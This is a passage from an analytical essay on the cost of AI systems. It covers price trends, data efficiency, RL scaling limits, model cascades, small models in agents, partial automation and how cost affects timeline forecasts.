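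Some of the other cuts seem to reflect real savings. Anthropic charged less for Claude Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5 because, it said, the new model needed less computing to serve. Other cuts were hard to see in the headline prices. In September, Anthropic kept the input and output prices of its Fable model the same but cut the charge for rereading earlier parts of a conversation by 75%. Woolf estimates that this made coding agents 70% to 75% cheaper to run, since they reread the whole conversation at every step. The saving would be smaller for agents that write a lot.

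A lower price can also come with a worse model. OpenAI halved its prices again with GPT-6 Sol on September 22, but Woolf judged its performance so poor that the cut had little value. A week later, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found comparable to the company's much more expensive Astra.

Average prices reflect both these cuts and changes in what customers buy. On the marketplace OpenRouter, the average price per token fell 83% between early January and mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). At that rate, the price would fall nearly eightfold in a year. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price for large models fell 39% in November alone. Yet overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted 129 price cuts and 123 price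 rises that month, and 83% of the paid models on OpenRouter didn't change price. Much of November's fall therefore probably came from customers moving to cheaper models, which may or may not do the same work.

Meanwhile, the cost of supplying AI was rising. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of renting GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, went up in 2026 while token prices plunged. Phillips attributes the plunge to cheap open models and the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and thinks sustained profits are unlikely any time soon. Companies can sell below cost while investors are willing to cover the losses, but they can't keep cutting prices at that rate unless their costs fall too.

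At least one company now plans to raise prices instead of cutting them. Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on December 1 and those of two cheaper Flash models to double on January 1, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026), a Japanese log of official price changes. If prices otherwise fall fivefold a year, one doubling adds about five months to the lag before a capability becomes cheap.

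A lasting shortage of chips and memory would matter much more. The 5.3-fold yearly fall in cost on the science questions came from better algorithms, cheaper chips and thinner margins, and it implies a lag of 4.1 years for a thousandfold gap. If chips stopped getting cheaper and margins stopped shrinking, algorithms alone would lower costs 3.2-fold a year, and the lag would be 5.9 years. If the cost of computing instead rose by half every year, the lag would be nine years.

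## Data efficiency and the cost of learning a skill

Price drops like the one on ARC-AGI-1 apply to tasks that some model can already do. If no model can do a task yet, someone has to pay to train one, and training may cost far more than running the model afterwards. The training cost depends partly on data efficiency, which is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data or practice. People are far more data-efficient than current AI systems, but this makes AI expensive only when too few users share the training cost.

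### A child's words and a model's tokens

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel roughly compares how much language people and AI models learn from. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, though for 10 to 100 trillion tokens it is 50,000- to 500,000-fold.

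The usual objection is that evolution has already trained the human brain. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. Patel puts the genome's size at 3 gigabytes, while *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page from Wellesley College, puts it at about 700 megabytes. The second figure is more accurate, since the genome has three billion letters and each takes two bits. Leading models take up terabytes. Genes also can't store any particular language, since children learn whichever one they hear. Evolution may instead have found a very good way of learning, which would take little space to store. AI developers would then have to find something similar.

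Children also see, hear and touch things. Patel estimates that counting this sensory data would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and shrink the gap to between 100- and 10,000-fold. But Patel doubts that the extra data explains much, because people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else.

The raw totals also don't account for breadth. A model's training text covers law, medicine, dozens of languages and most programming languages, which is more than anyone learns in a lifetime. A fairer measure is how much data an educated learner needs for one more skill. Prior knowledge helps people a great deal with this. When Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game in 2018, so that players couldn't recognise things like ladders and enemies, the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to more than 20.

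Models now have plenty of prior knowledge too, but they still seem to need far more examples than people do. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. By Patel's estimate, Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier life as training.

### Spreading the cost of teaching

A simple cost model shows when this matters:

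cost per use = (data + training) ÷ number of uses + running cost.

In one invented case, a developer pays experts to show a model how to turn old documents into polished Word files. Real data companies recruit people for this work. In a second invented case, a biology lab wants a model to tell whether a dot on its slides is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A biologist labels 2,000 images at $1 each, and an engineer charges $8,000 to set up and run the training. The lab uses the model on 5,000 images, then changes how it prepares slides and has to start again.

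| | Word files, for everyone | Slides, for one lab |
|---|---|---|
| Data | $20 million | $2,000 |
| Training | $10 million | $8,000 |
| Number of uses | 100 million | 5,000 |
| Data and training, per use | $0.30 | $2.00 |
| Running cost, per use | $0.20 | $0.01 |
| Total per use | $0.50 | $2.01 |
| Cost of a person, per use | $15 | $1 |

The Word model is much cheaper than a person even though it learns very inefficiently. If it needed only a hundredth of the data and training, the cost per document would fall from 50 cents to about 20, a small saving when a person costs $15. Patel makes the same point about the leading companies, which can use what a model learns in billions of sessions.

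The slide model costs a hundredth as much per image as the biologist, but twice as much in total once data and training are included. Data and training cost $10,000 and the model saves $0.99 per image, so it breaks even after about 10,100 images ($10,000 ÷ $0.99). Two or three labs could share the model if they prepared their slides the same way.

Better data efficiency alone would not make the slide model worth building. If it needed 20 labels instead of 2,000, the lab would still have to pay the engineer, and each image would cost $1.61. But if the model could learn roughly as a new assistant does, from 20 corrections by the biologist and with no engineer involved, each image would cost less than two cents.

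### Learning on the job

The macrophage example comes from a dinner that Patel describes in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist said AI would struggle with the task, and an AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem. Patel thought this missed the point, because people are valuable when nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small part of their job, and those parts differ between labs and from day to day. He thinks developers could not automate even one whole job by training a fixed set of skills into a model.

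The missing ability is continual learning, which means improving from experience while working. Patel argued this in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Language models can pick up a user's preferences during a session, but they lose most of this when the session ends. Patel compared writing better instructions for them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving notes for the next. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite the podcast's transcripts, but Patel still paid a person to do it because the person got better at it. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a human. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also treat fast learning as a separate requirement in their forecast.

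Patel considers the objection that training a skill once and sharing it is cheaper than having every customer's copy learn it again. This is true of common tools such as web browsers, but Patel believes that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge of one company. If so, the costs of most work would be more like those of the lab's slides than those of the Word files. Patel supports this view with examples but does not measure how much work is of each kind.

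In a comment on the June essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that people learn on the job by something like reinforcement learning, noticing whether something went well or badly and adjusting. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thought an AI could probably run the training for Patel's podcast tasks itself, although nobody had turned this into an easy-to-use product. In the lab, such an AI would replace the engineer. If it could set up and run the training for $500, each image would cost 51 cents, about half the biologist's price, even without any improvement in data efficiency.

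Patel's forecast changed sharply in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, mainly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Patel argues that much of AI research also consists of well-defined problems with checkable results, such as whether a new method lowers a model's loss.

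In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, which appeared 11 days later, Patel still held that models lack basic learning abilities, and remarked that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". In December 2025 Patel had found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build a system that has it, but now thinks they can do the research without that ability. If they can, the cost of inventing a better learner would be shared, like that of the Word model, and labs with odd slides would benefit along with everyone else.

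Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is working on the problem directly. He co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026).

### Thousands of practice environments

Developers may also be able to train a model so broadly that it needs little extra teaching for each new task. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued this in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, written for Mechanize, a company that builds environments for reinforcement learning (RL), which are practice tasks with automatic scoring.

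Barnett and colleagues compare the RL of 2025 to language models before GPT-3, when developers usually had to fine-tune a model separately for each task. GPT-3 was trained on so much varied text that it could often do a new task from a few examples in its instructions. They expect the same to happen when developers train models on thousands of varied environments. The biologist could then show the model a few slides and start work.

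Teaching an AI model a skill can take a great deal of practice. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person who spent five minutes on each would need nearly six years of nonstop work to finish them. Barnett and colleagues estimate that training a model through practice would take about 10,000 years' worth of tasks to use as much computing as the largest pre-training runs, in which models learn to predict text. Paying people $50 an hour for that much work would cost about $4.4 billion. Barnett and colleagues propose getting the tasks from existing software instead. The model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write one that behaves identically, so a computer can compare the two programs.

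Mechanize has a commercial interest in this forecast, but its founders acknowledge that good tests are hard to write and that programmers seldom have to copy a program exactly. They also doubt that such training would be enough to automate all labour. In June 2026, according to Patel, companies were still paying hundreds of experts for examples of each skill, and the firms that supplied the data were earning billions of dollars a year. Skills evidently did not transfer well enough to make that spending unnecessary.

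Ege Erdil, one of the three founders, still expects the full automation of work to take years, with a median date of 2040, according to the introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The introduction also says Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, by 2027. That would be good evidence of broad learning if developers did not train the system on each game first.

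### One bit at the end of a long task

Ord doubts that developers can afford to scale up RL much further. In pre-training, every token of text shows the model what it should have predicted. If the model's uncertainty is two bits per token, a text of 10,000 tokens supplies about 20,000 bits of information. In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model writes 10,000 tokens and then learns only whether the attempt passed. That supplies at most one bit, and it supplies a full bit only if success and failure were equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, it gets an average of 0.08 bits per attempt. The score also doesn't show which tokens led to the result, and a longer task spreads the same bit over more tokens.

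*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a forum page about Ord's essays, gives Ord's estimate that RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Counting bits somewhat undervalues RL's information, because most of the bits in a text concern its wording, while the one bit from a test shows whether the method worked. Ord accepts that RL has taken some systems past human ability, which imitation rarely does.

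In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated how much extra computing of each kind would produce the same gain.

| Gain | Pre-training | Inference | RL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 80% on AIME, a mathematics test | No estimate | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One generation, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The AIME figures come from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3, some of which have no numbers on the computing axis. The figures for a whole generation are even rougher, because Ord combined the AIME result with other researchers' estimates of how inference compares with pre-training.

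RL was nonetheless good value at first because developers had used so little of it. Raising its cost from 1% to 10% of the cost of pre-training adds only 9% to the total. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, as it appeared to for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that developers had nearly exhausted the cheap gains from RL and would have to rely more on inference.

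How soon RL stops being worth the money depends on how many people use the model. Suppose a developer has spent $1 billion on training, half of it on RL, and pays $5 billion a year for inference. Ten times as much RL would cost another $4.5 billion. By Ord's figures, having the model write three times as many tokens would give the same gain but add $10 billion a year, so the extra RL is clearly the better buy. The next tenfold increase in RL would cost another $45 billion and take four and a half years to pay for itself, which is longer than most models stay in use.

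Critics have questioned the exchange rates. On hard tasks, an older model's score curve flattens, and extra inference may never match what better training achieves. GPT-4o levels off at tasks that take people about ten minutes, while GPT-5 reaches tasks that take them two hours. Ord's slopes also describe the RL methods of 2024 and 2025, and developers have strong reasons to look for better ones. A commenter in the discussion thread raised OpenAI's argument that the value of its models is growing exponentially along with their cost.

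Progress has continued since Ord wrote. About a year later, by Patel's account, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. This is evidence against reading Ord's figures to mean that progress would soon stop. It is weaker evidence about the figures themselves, because developers rarely publish how much they spend on each kind of training. Ord had in any case expected companies to return to pre-training for some of their gains.

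### Buying data with compute

Developers who are short of data but not of chips can try to train better models on the data they have. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tests how far this can go. It cites estimates that the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold a year, while web text grows by only 3%.

Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be about what Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood. The standard way to use more compute is to train a larger model and show it the same text several times. Beyond a point this made the models worse, because they began to memorise the text. To discourage memorising, the researchers used weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero, and the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. Finally, they used an ensemble, which averages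 the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text.

| Method | Best loss, with unlimited compute | Data saving, measured | Data saving, with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | Baseline | Baseline |
| More weight decay | 3.43 | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| More weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

A saving of 3.75 times means the standard method would need 3.75 times as much text to reach the same loss. The figures for unlimited compute are extrapolations from fitted curves, except for the standard method's. The savings were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens, still thousands of times fewer than developers use for a leading model.

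Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. Kim and colleagues avoided this by distilling the ensemble into a single small model, trained on the original text and on new text the ensemble generated. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, so nearly all the extra compute goes into training, and its cost can be spread across many users.

Kim and colleagues got their largest gain by further training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. That figure is probably too high, because they improved the training settings for the small data set but kept the original settings for the large one. Better settings account for about half of the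 improvement on the small set.

Compute can therefore replace some data, but it takes a lot of compute. The best ensemble took about ten times as much training compute as the best single model, if each of its five members saw the text twice as often, as was usual in these experiments. The data saving rose from 2.09 to 3.75 times, so ten times the compute had the same effect as about 1.8 times the data. At fourfold growth a year, developers get ten times as much compute every 20 months, while the web grows by about 5%. Using more compute to replace data still makes sense for a company that has run out of text, but each increase helps less, since even unlimited compute would raise the data saving by only another factor of 1.4.

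Patel reached a similar limit from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28,

where E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a computing budget between parameters and data in the best way, the parameter term is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss. The developer could then manage with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. The formula assumes standard training on fresh text, so it doesn't rule out better methods, but it does show that size alone can't close a gap of 50,000-fold. The BabyLM results fit this picture, since transformers trained on a human amount of text have reached only the level of GPT-2.

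Better data also saves compute. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, trained small models with the published methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and reported the results for the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026. Data improvements cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and model improvements cut it 3.7-fold. Epoch AI also suspects that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may help large models less. Most of the gains they measured came from better filtering of the same web pages, which can't keep producing gains forever.

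None of this would help the biology lab much. If its training run uses $20 of computing and the same rate applies to images, using ten times as much computing would cost another $180 and save about 890 labels. The price per image would fall from $2.01 to $1.87, which is still more than the $1 it would cost to have the biologist do it.

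## Specialised, combined and partial systems as cheaper alternatives

The biology lab would do best to keep its biologist, because a person costs less than a specially trained model. For other jobs the cheapest option is a machine, though not necessarily the most capable one. Instead of a general agent, an employer might use a modular system built from narrow components, a small model with a large one as backup, or a system that does part of the work and leaves the rest to people. If any of these meets the required standard for less money, the general agent is not cost-competitive, even if it is cheaper than a person.

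### Many bounded services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general ability does not have to come from a general agent. He describes a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded task such as translating a text or planning a route. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new services when nothing suitable exists. Together they could do whatever a single general agent could, so Drexler counts the collection as general intelligence.

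The argument so far is about what is possible. No single task needs every skill, so different systems can hold different skills as long as something can fill the gaps. Drexler pictures tasks as a space and services as tiles that cover it, with broader tiles underneath to cover the gaps. One broader tile is a system that trains a new model on demand, which is slow and expensive the first time someone needs that model.

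Drexler's other premises are about cost. Specialised systems can learn in parallel, because subjects like organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other. Developers can also train a component thoroughly and then reuse it. For example, a car may do better with a general model of human behaviour than with one trained only on driving, because children chasing balls are rare on roads but common in playgrounds. Drexler answers the criticism that so many separate systems would be expensive to develop by saying that developers already build broad systems from narrower ones. This described the field fairly in 2019, but it doesn't compare the cost of the two approaches.

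Language models changed that comparison soon afterwards. Suppose an economy has 1,000 tasks to automate, and training a separate model for each costs $100 million, or $100 billion in all. Suppose also that a general model costs $10 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each task, or $11 billion in all. The general model would cost about a hundred times as much as a specialised one for a single task, but it would be cheaper for more than about 100 tasks. Drexler points out that the cost of training a system can be spread over all its copies. With a general model, that cost can also be spread over all its tasks.

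A specialised model can still save money once the general model exists, because a smaller model costs less to run. Developers can distil it from the general model, which avoids the full cost of training from scratch. The choice between general and specialised systems then depends mainly on the cost of running them, fitting them together and checking their work.

### Why agents may win anyway

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern compares tool AIs, which only provide information and leave people to decide what to do with it, with agent AIs, which act by themselves. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools, partly because people are slow and expensive. Gwern thinks a more important reason is that a system that can choose its own actions also learns and reasons better.

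Keeping a person involved limits how much a better tool can save. Suppose a tool takes one minute to analyse a case and a person takes another minute to approve the result. Even an infinitely fast tool could only halve the total time. Similarly, if the tool costs $1 a case and the review costs $9, making the tool free saves 10%, while removing the reviewer saves 90%. As tools get cheaper, removing the person saves a larger share of the total cost, so employers may accept an agent that works without review even if it is worse in other ways.

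Gwern argues that agents are also more capable than tools, and offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent that takes no actions is a tool, so an agent can always match a tool if it has enough data to learn when not to act. Like the theorems about transformers, this proof concerns only what is possible, however much data and computing that takes. Gwern also claims that agents get better results with less data and computing. An agent can choose what to look at next, much as a medical trial can stop early if researchers analyse the results as they arrive. The savings will vary by task.

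Drexler and Gwern disagree less than their titles suggest. Drexler argues against putting every skill into one system, and Gwern argues against leaving every action to people, so a narrow agent that books freight without supervision is consistent with both arguments. Drexler even includes agents among the possible services. They differ more about large decisions. Drexler expects senior people to keep control of strategy, where quality matters more than speed, while Gwern expects competition to keep pushing people out. Their disagreement depends on how much a delay matters, since a trading firm can lose money by waiting a second but a company choosing a factory site can wait a week for its board.

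### Trying a cheap model first

A buyer can combine models instead of using one for everything. In a cascade, a cheap model tries each task first, and a stronger model takes over if the result fails a check. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) gives FrugalGPT and AutoMix as examples.

Let c be the price of an attempt by the cheap model, C the price of an attempt by the strong one, v the cost of a check, and p the chance that the cheap model's answer passes. The expected cost of a task is

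c + v + (1 − p)C.

Using the strong model every time costs C, so the cascade saves

pC − c − v.

Suppose the strong model costs $1.00 a task and completes 85% of tasks. The cheap model costs $0.10 and completes 65%, all of which the strong model could also do. If the check makes no mistakes, the cascade completes the same 85% as the strong model alone.

| Cost of a check | Cascade's cost per task | Saving per task |
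|---|---|---|
| Free | $0.45 | $0.55 |
| $0.20 | $0.65 | $0.35 |
| $0.55 | $1.00 | None |
| $2.00 | $2.45 | A loss of $1.45 |

A modest rise in the cheap model's success rate can save more than a large cut in its price. If the model cost $0.02 instead of $0.10, a fiftieth of the strong model's price instead of a tenth, the saving would rise by only 8 cents. Raising its success rate from 65% to 75% would add 10 cents. Most of the money goes on the tasks the cheap model fails, so a buyer comparing cheap models should look at success rates first.

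The check can also make mistakes. If a free check passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the cascade costs $0.48 a task and completes 83%. If it passes half of the wrong answers, the cost falls to $0.34 but the success rate falls to 75%. The cost falls because the worse check sends fewer tasks to the strong model, and a buyer who looks only at the bill would mistake this for an improvement.

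A router avoids the first attempt by predicting which model a task needs. Siraj and Barbati describe a 2026 test by Nowak on 500 business prompts, in which routing between two models cut costs by 37.4%. Routing gave sufficient answers to 94.4% of the prompts, compared with 94.6% for the stronger model alone.

Routing tasks to agents is harder because a short description may not reveal how difficult a long task will be. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, 2026) reports that established routers based on task descriptions either did worse than the largest agent or failed to cut costs, and often both. The paper instead proposes an auction in which each agent submits a short plan and the system chooses one by weighing its expected value against its cost. A plan costs much less than a full attempt and is better evidence than the task description of whether the agent understands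 the task.

### Small models inside agents

An agent makes many calls to a language model, and most of them may be easy. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that small models should handle most of these calls. It defines a small model as one that runs fast enough on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models under 10 billion parameters. It estimates that serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

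Belcak and colleagues point out that developers build agents by giving a general model long instructions that confine it to a few narrow functions, such as filling in a form for another program. A small model trained for one of those functions might do as well. Developers can get the training data by recording the agent's calls, then sort the calls into recurring types and train a small model for each. Belcak and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb.

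Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues tested the idea in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) on Wactorz, a working system that controls household devices. Wactorz calls a model for five tasks: working out what the user wants, classifying the request, choosing commands for the devices, planning longer automations and writing the code to run them. The researchers gave nine models 280 cases. Seven ran on a local computer, and the other two were Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic hosts and charges for.

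| Set-up | Cases correct | Hosted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 for everything | 95.4% | $12.13 |
| Sonnet 5 for plans and code, local models for the rest | 93.9% | $2.15 |
| Haiku 4.5 for plans and code, local models for the rest | 92.5% | $0.56 |
| Best local model for each type of call | 91.8% | $0 |

Moving plans and code from local models to Sonnet 5 gained six correct cases at 36 cents each. Moving everything else to Sonnet 5 gained only four more, at about $2.50 each. When Sonnet 5 did everything, choosing device commands took 81% of the spending because each call included a list of every device in the building, averaging some 28,000 tokens. Yet these calls were easy enough that a local model with 12 billion parameters got 95.7% of them right.

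Kasnesis and colleagues then tried 46 requests on a live system and had a person judge the results. Sonnet 5 alone handled 40 correctly for $2.47. The mixed set-up handled 39 for $0.70, and the local models alone handled 36. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference in quality, but the results suggest that most of the spending on the hosted model was unnecessary.

These results support Belcak and colleagues only in part. On device commands, the best model under 10 billion parameters scored 82%, well below the 12-billion model. Size was also a poor guide to accuracy, since one 4-billion model did worse on these commands than a 2-billion model from the same family. The type of error mattered too. When users asked for devices that the building didn't have, one small model switched on something else 87% of the time. Another avoided this error only because it returned an empty list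 for every request and so never switched on any device.

The zero in the table also excludes the cost of the computer and its electricity. In the live test, the mixed set-up saved $1.77 over 46 requests, or about 4 cents each. At that rate, a $4,000 local computer with no other use would take about 104,000 requests to pay for itself, which is nearly six years for a household making 50 requests a day. A hosting company can keep the same computer busy with requests from thousands of homes. Belcak and colleagues accept that such economies of scale, and the wages of maintenance staff, might outweigh the advantage of small models, and they consider the question unsettled.

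### Where the cheap model stops being cheap

Savings on single calls can disappear over a long task. Siraj and Barbati compare a model that gets each step right 95% of the time with one that gets it right 99% of the time but uses ten times as much energy per call. On a 20-step task in which every step must succeed, the first model succeeds 36% of the time and the second 82%. Because failed attempts also use energy, the first model's advantage per completed task falls from tenfold to about fourfold.

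If the models' success rates per step are r and R, and their prices per step are c and C, the two cost the same per completed task at a length of

n = ln(C ÷ c) ÷ ln(R ÷ r) steps.

A tenfold difference in price therefore lasts until 56 steps. At 100 steps, the "cheap" model costs six times as much as the other.

Siraj and Barbati ran a pilot with 15 open-weight models on two artificial tasks, and mostly predicted correctly the task lengths at which models changed rank in energy use, cost or time. At 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy per completed task as one with 27 billion. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion.

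Checking can reverse this result, as it did when an employer divided a 40-hour task into pieces. If a free and reliable check follows every step, the agent repeats only the failed step, and the 95% model stays about 9.6 times cheaper at any length. Small models therefore suit long tasks with cheap checks along the way, but are much less suited to those with a single test at the end. Retries don't help if a mistake can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong person.

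Even on short tasks, a larger model may be worth its price. In one comparison in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), replacing a small model with a large one raised an agent's success rate by 26.7 percentage points and its cost by 2.7 cents a task. Each extra success therefore cost about 10 cents (7 to 19 cents across the 95% confidence interval for the gain). At that price, the large model is the better choice for anyone who would otherwise pay a person to deal with the failures.

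The drop in quality can also be much larger than in the household test. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents that worked through web pages completed 68.9% of 729 business tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 34.8% and 25.0% with two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters. A better interface can recover some of this loss, which makes it a cheaper alternative to a better model. When the weaker of the two open-weight models typed commands into a terminal instead of using web pages, it completed 46.1% of the tasks at about a fifth of the cost.

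### The price of fitting parts together

A modular system also has drawbacks that a single model avoids. Someone has to build the connections between components, and each component needs enough context to do its part. If five components each read the same 30,000-token file, the operator pays for 150,000 tokens. If the first component passes on a summary instead, the rest cost less to run but may miss a detail that the summary left out. Errors can also accumulate across components and hand-offs. If any mistake spoils the whole, three components that are each independently right 95% of the time give a correct result 86% of the time. Two hand-offs that each lose something important 3% of the time lower this to 81%.

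*Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026) compared models under 10 billion parameters working alone, as a single agent with tools, and as a team of agents. The single agent with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost, while teams added overhead for limited gains.

When a task already needs several agents, giving the easier roles to smaller models can save money. *Dr. MAS* (2026) trained a three-agent search system that kept a 7-billion-parameter model for checking but used 3-billion-parameter models for searching and answering. This cut the cost by 41.8% with almost no loss of performance. The small models' tokens were 80% cheaper, so the saving implies that they handled only about half of the tokens. Making them even cheaper would not reduce the cost of the other half.

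The household system had problems that testing each call separately could not have revealed. Some generated programs always read zero because of a fault in the surrounding software, even though the model had written the code correctly. Kasnesis and colleagues also found that the system answered several requests from a catalogue of ready-made automations, without using a model to write code, so its cheapest component was ordinary software.

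Falling prices make it harder to recover the cost of integration. Suppose an engineer charges $20,000 to set up the cascade with the free check, and the firm runs 12,000 tasks a year. The cascade saves 55 cents a task, or $6,600 in the first year. If the prices of both models fall fivefold a year, it saves $1,320 in the second year and $264 in the third. Total savings never exceed $8,250, so the firm should use the strong model and wait for its price to fall. A firm with a million tasks a year would recover the cost in about two weeks.

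### Leaving part of the work to people

The cheapest system may also be one that automates only part of a task. Svanberg and colleagues considered only whether a firm would gain by automating a whole vision task, whereas Li and colleagues let firms choose how much of each task to automate. Li and colleagues covered 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 workers and experts about the accuracy each task requires. They also used GPT-4o to break the tasks into smaller visual decisions, which people then checked.

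Li and colleagues estimate the labour saved using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. People generally take longer to decide when more uncertainty remains. A worker who sorts objects into eight equally likely categories must resolve three bits per object. If a model narrows the choice to two equally likely categories and leaves the final decision to the worker, one bit remains. In the simplest version of this approach, the worker then needs about a third of the original time.

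The last part of a task is usually the most expensive to automate. Suppose an office pays clerks $100,000 a year to sort scanned forms. A model trained on 1,000 labelled forms, at $1 each, leaves 40% of the work to the clerks. If additional data reduces that share as it reduces the error rate in Svanberg and colleagues' formula, each halving requires about 320 times as many labels. The steps compare as follows, ignoring running costs.

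| Work left to clerks | Labels needed | Extra saving per office, per year | Offices needed to recover the cost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,000 | $60,000 | 1 |
| 20% | 320,000 | $20,000 | 16 |
| 10% | About 100 million | $10,000 | About 10,000 |

For one office, only the first step is worth its cost. A company that sells the system to 16 offices can afford the second, and only a service with thousands of customers can afford the third. Li and colleagues find the same pattern in their data. Most of the saving comes from partial automation when each firm builds its own system, but firms that adopt a shared system usually automate most of each task.

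Whether this conflicts with Gwern's argument that people are the bottleneck depends on what the people do. If a clerk has to approve every form, automation saves little until the clerk is no longer needed. But a clerk is a cheap way to finish the job if the system passes on only the doubtful forms. Partial automation therefore depends on how well a model can flag its own likely mistakes, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

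Li and colleagues expect their reasoning to apply to language models, because these also improve with diminishing returns and can share fixed costs among many users. The comparison is sound in both respects, but their estimate that only about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating doesn't carry over. It describes firms that pay to adapt their own vision systems, whereas a firm can rent a language model by the token and start work the same day. With little fixed cost to recover, even a small firm may find many tasks worth automating. Li and colleagues expect the share worth automating to be considerably larger once other kinds of AI are included.

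Their method also treats a task as a set of choices among known categories, which describes sorting emails well but writing a contract badly. A lawyer who receives a flawed draft can't just resolve the few remaining bits of uncertainty, and may have to read the whole document to find the flaw. For such work, the cost of checking may limit automation more than the cost of training does.

Li and colleagues also argue that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, not a stage on the way to full automation. This is less certain because it assumes the last few points of accuracy will stay expensive compared with wages. Chess is a counterexample. Gwern writes that people who played alongside chess programs at first chose most of the moves, later picked among the programs' suggestions, and by about 2007 were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

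## How timeline estimates change when cost is counted

An office may leave its hardest forms to clerks because a model that could sort them all would cost more than it saves. Some forecasters would say that AI can already do the whole job, while others wouldn't say so until the model costs less than the clerks. Published forecasts of advanced AI differ in the same way, so two dates that seem to conflict may refer to different milestones.

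### Which forecasts include a price

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered a similar question about every occupation. The combined forecasts were a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

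Price does not explain this 69-year gap, because both definitions contain the words "better and more cheaply". In both cases, respondents also had to judge feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. They note that the occupation question followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and that only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Small changes in wording clearly affect the estimates. When respondents gave the year in which the chance would reach 50%, the answer for all tasks was 17 years away. When they gave the chance by certain years, their answers implied 34 years.

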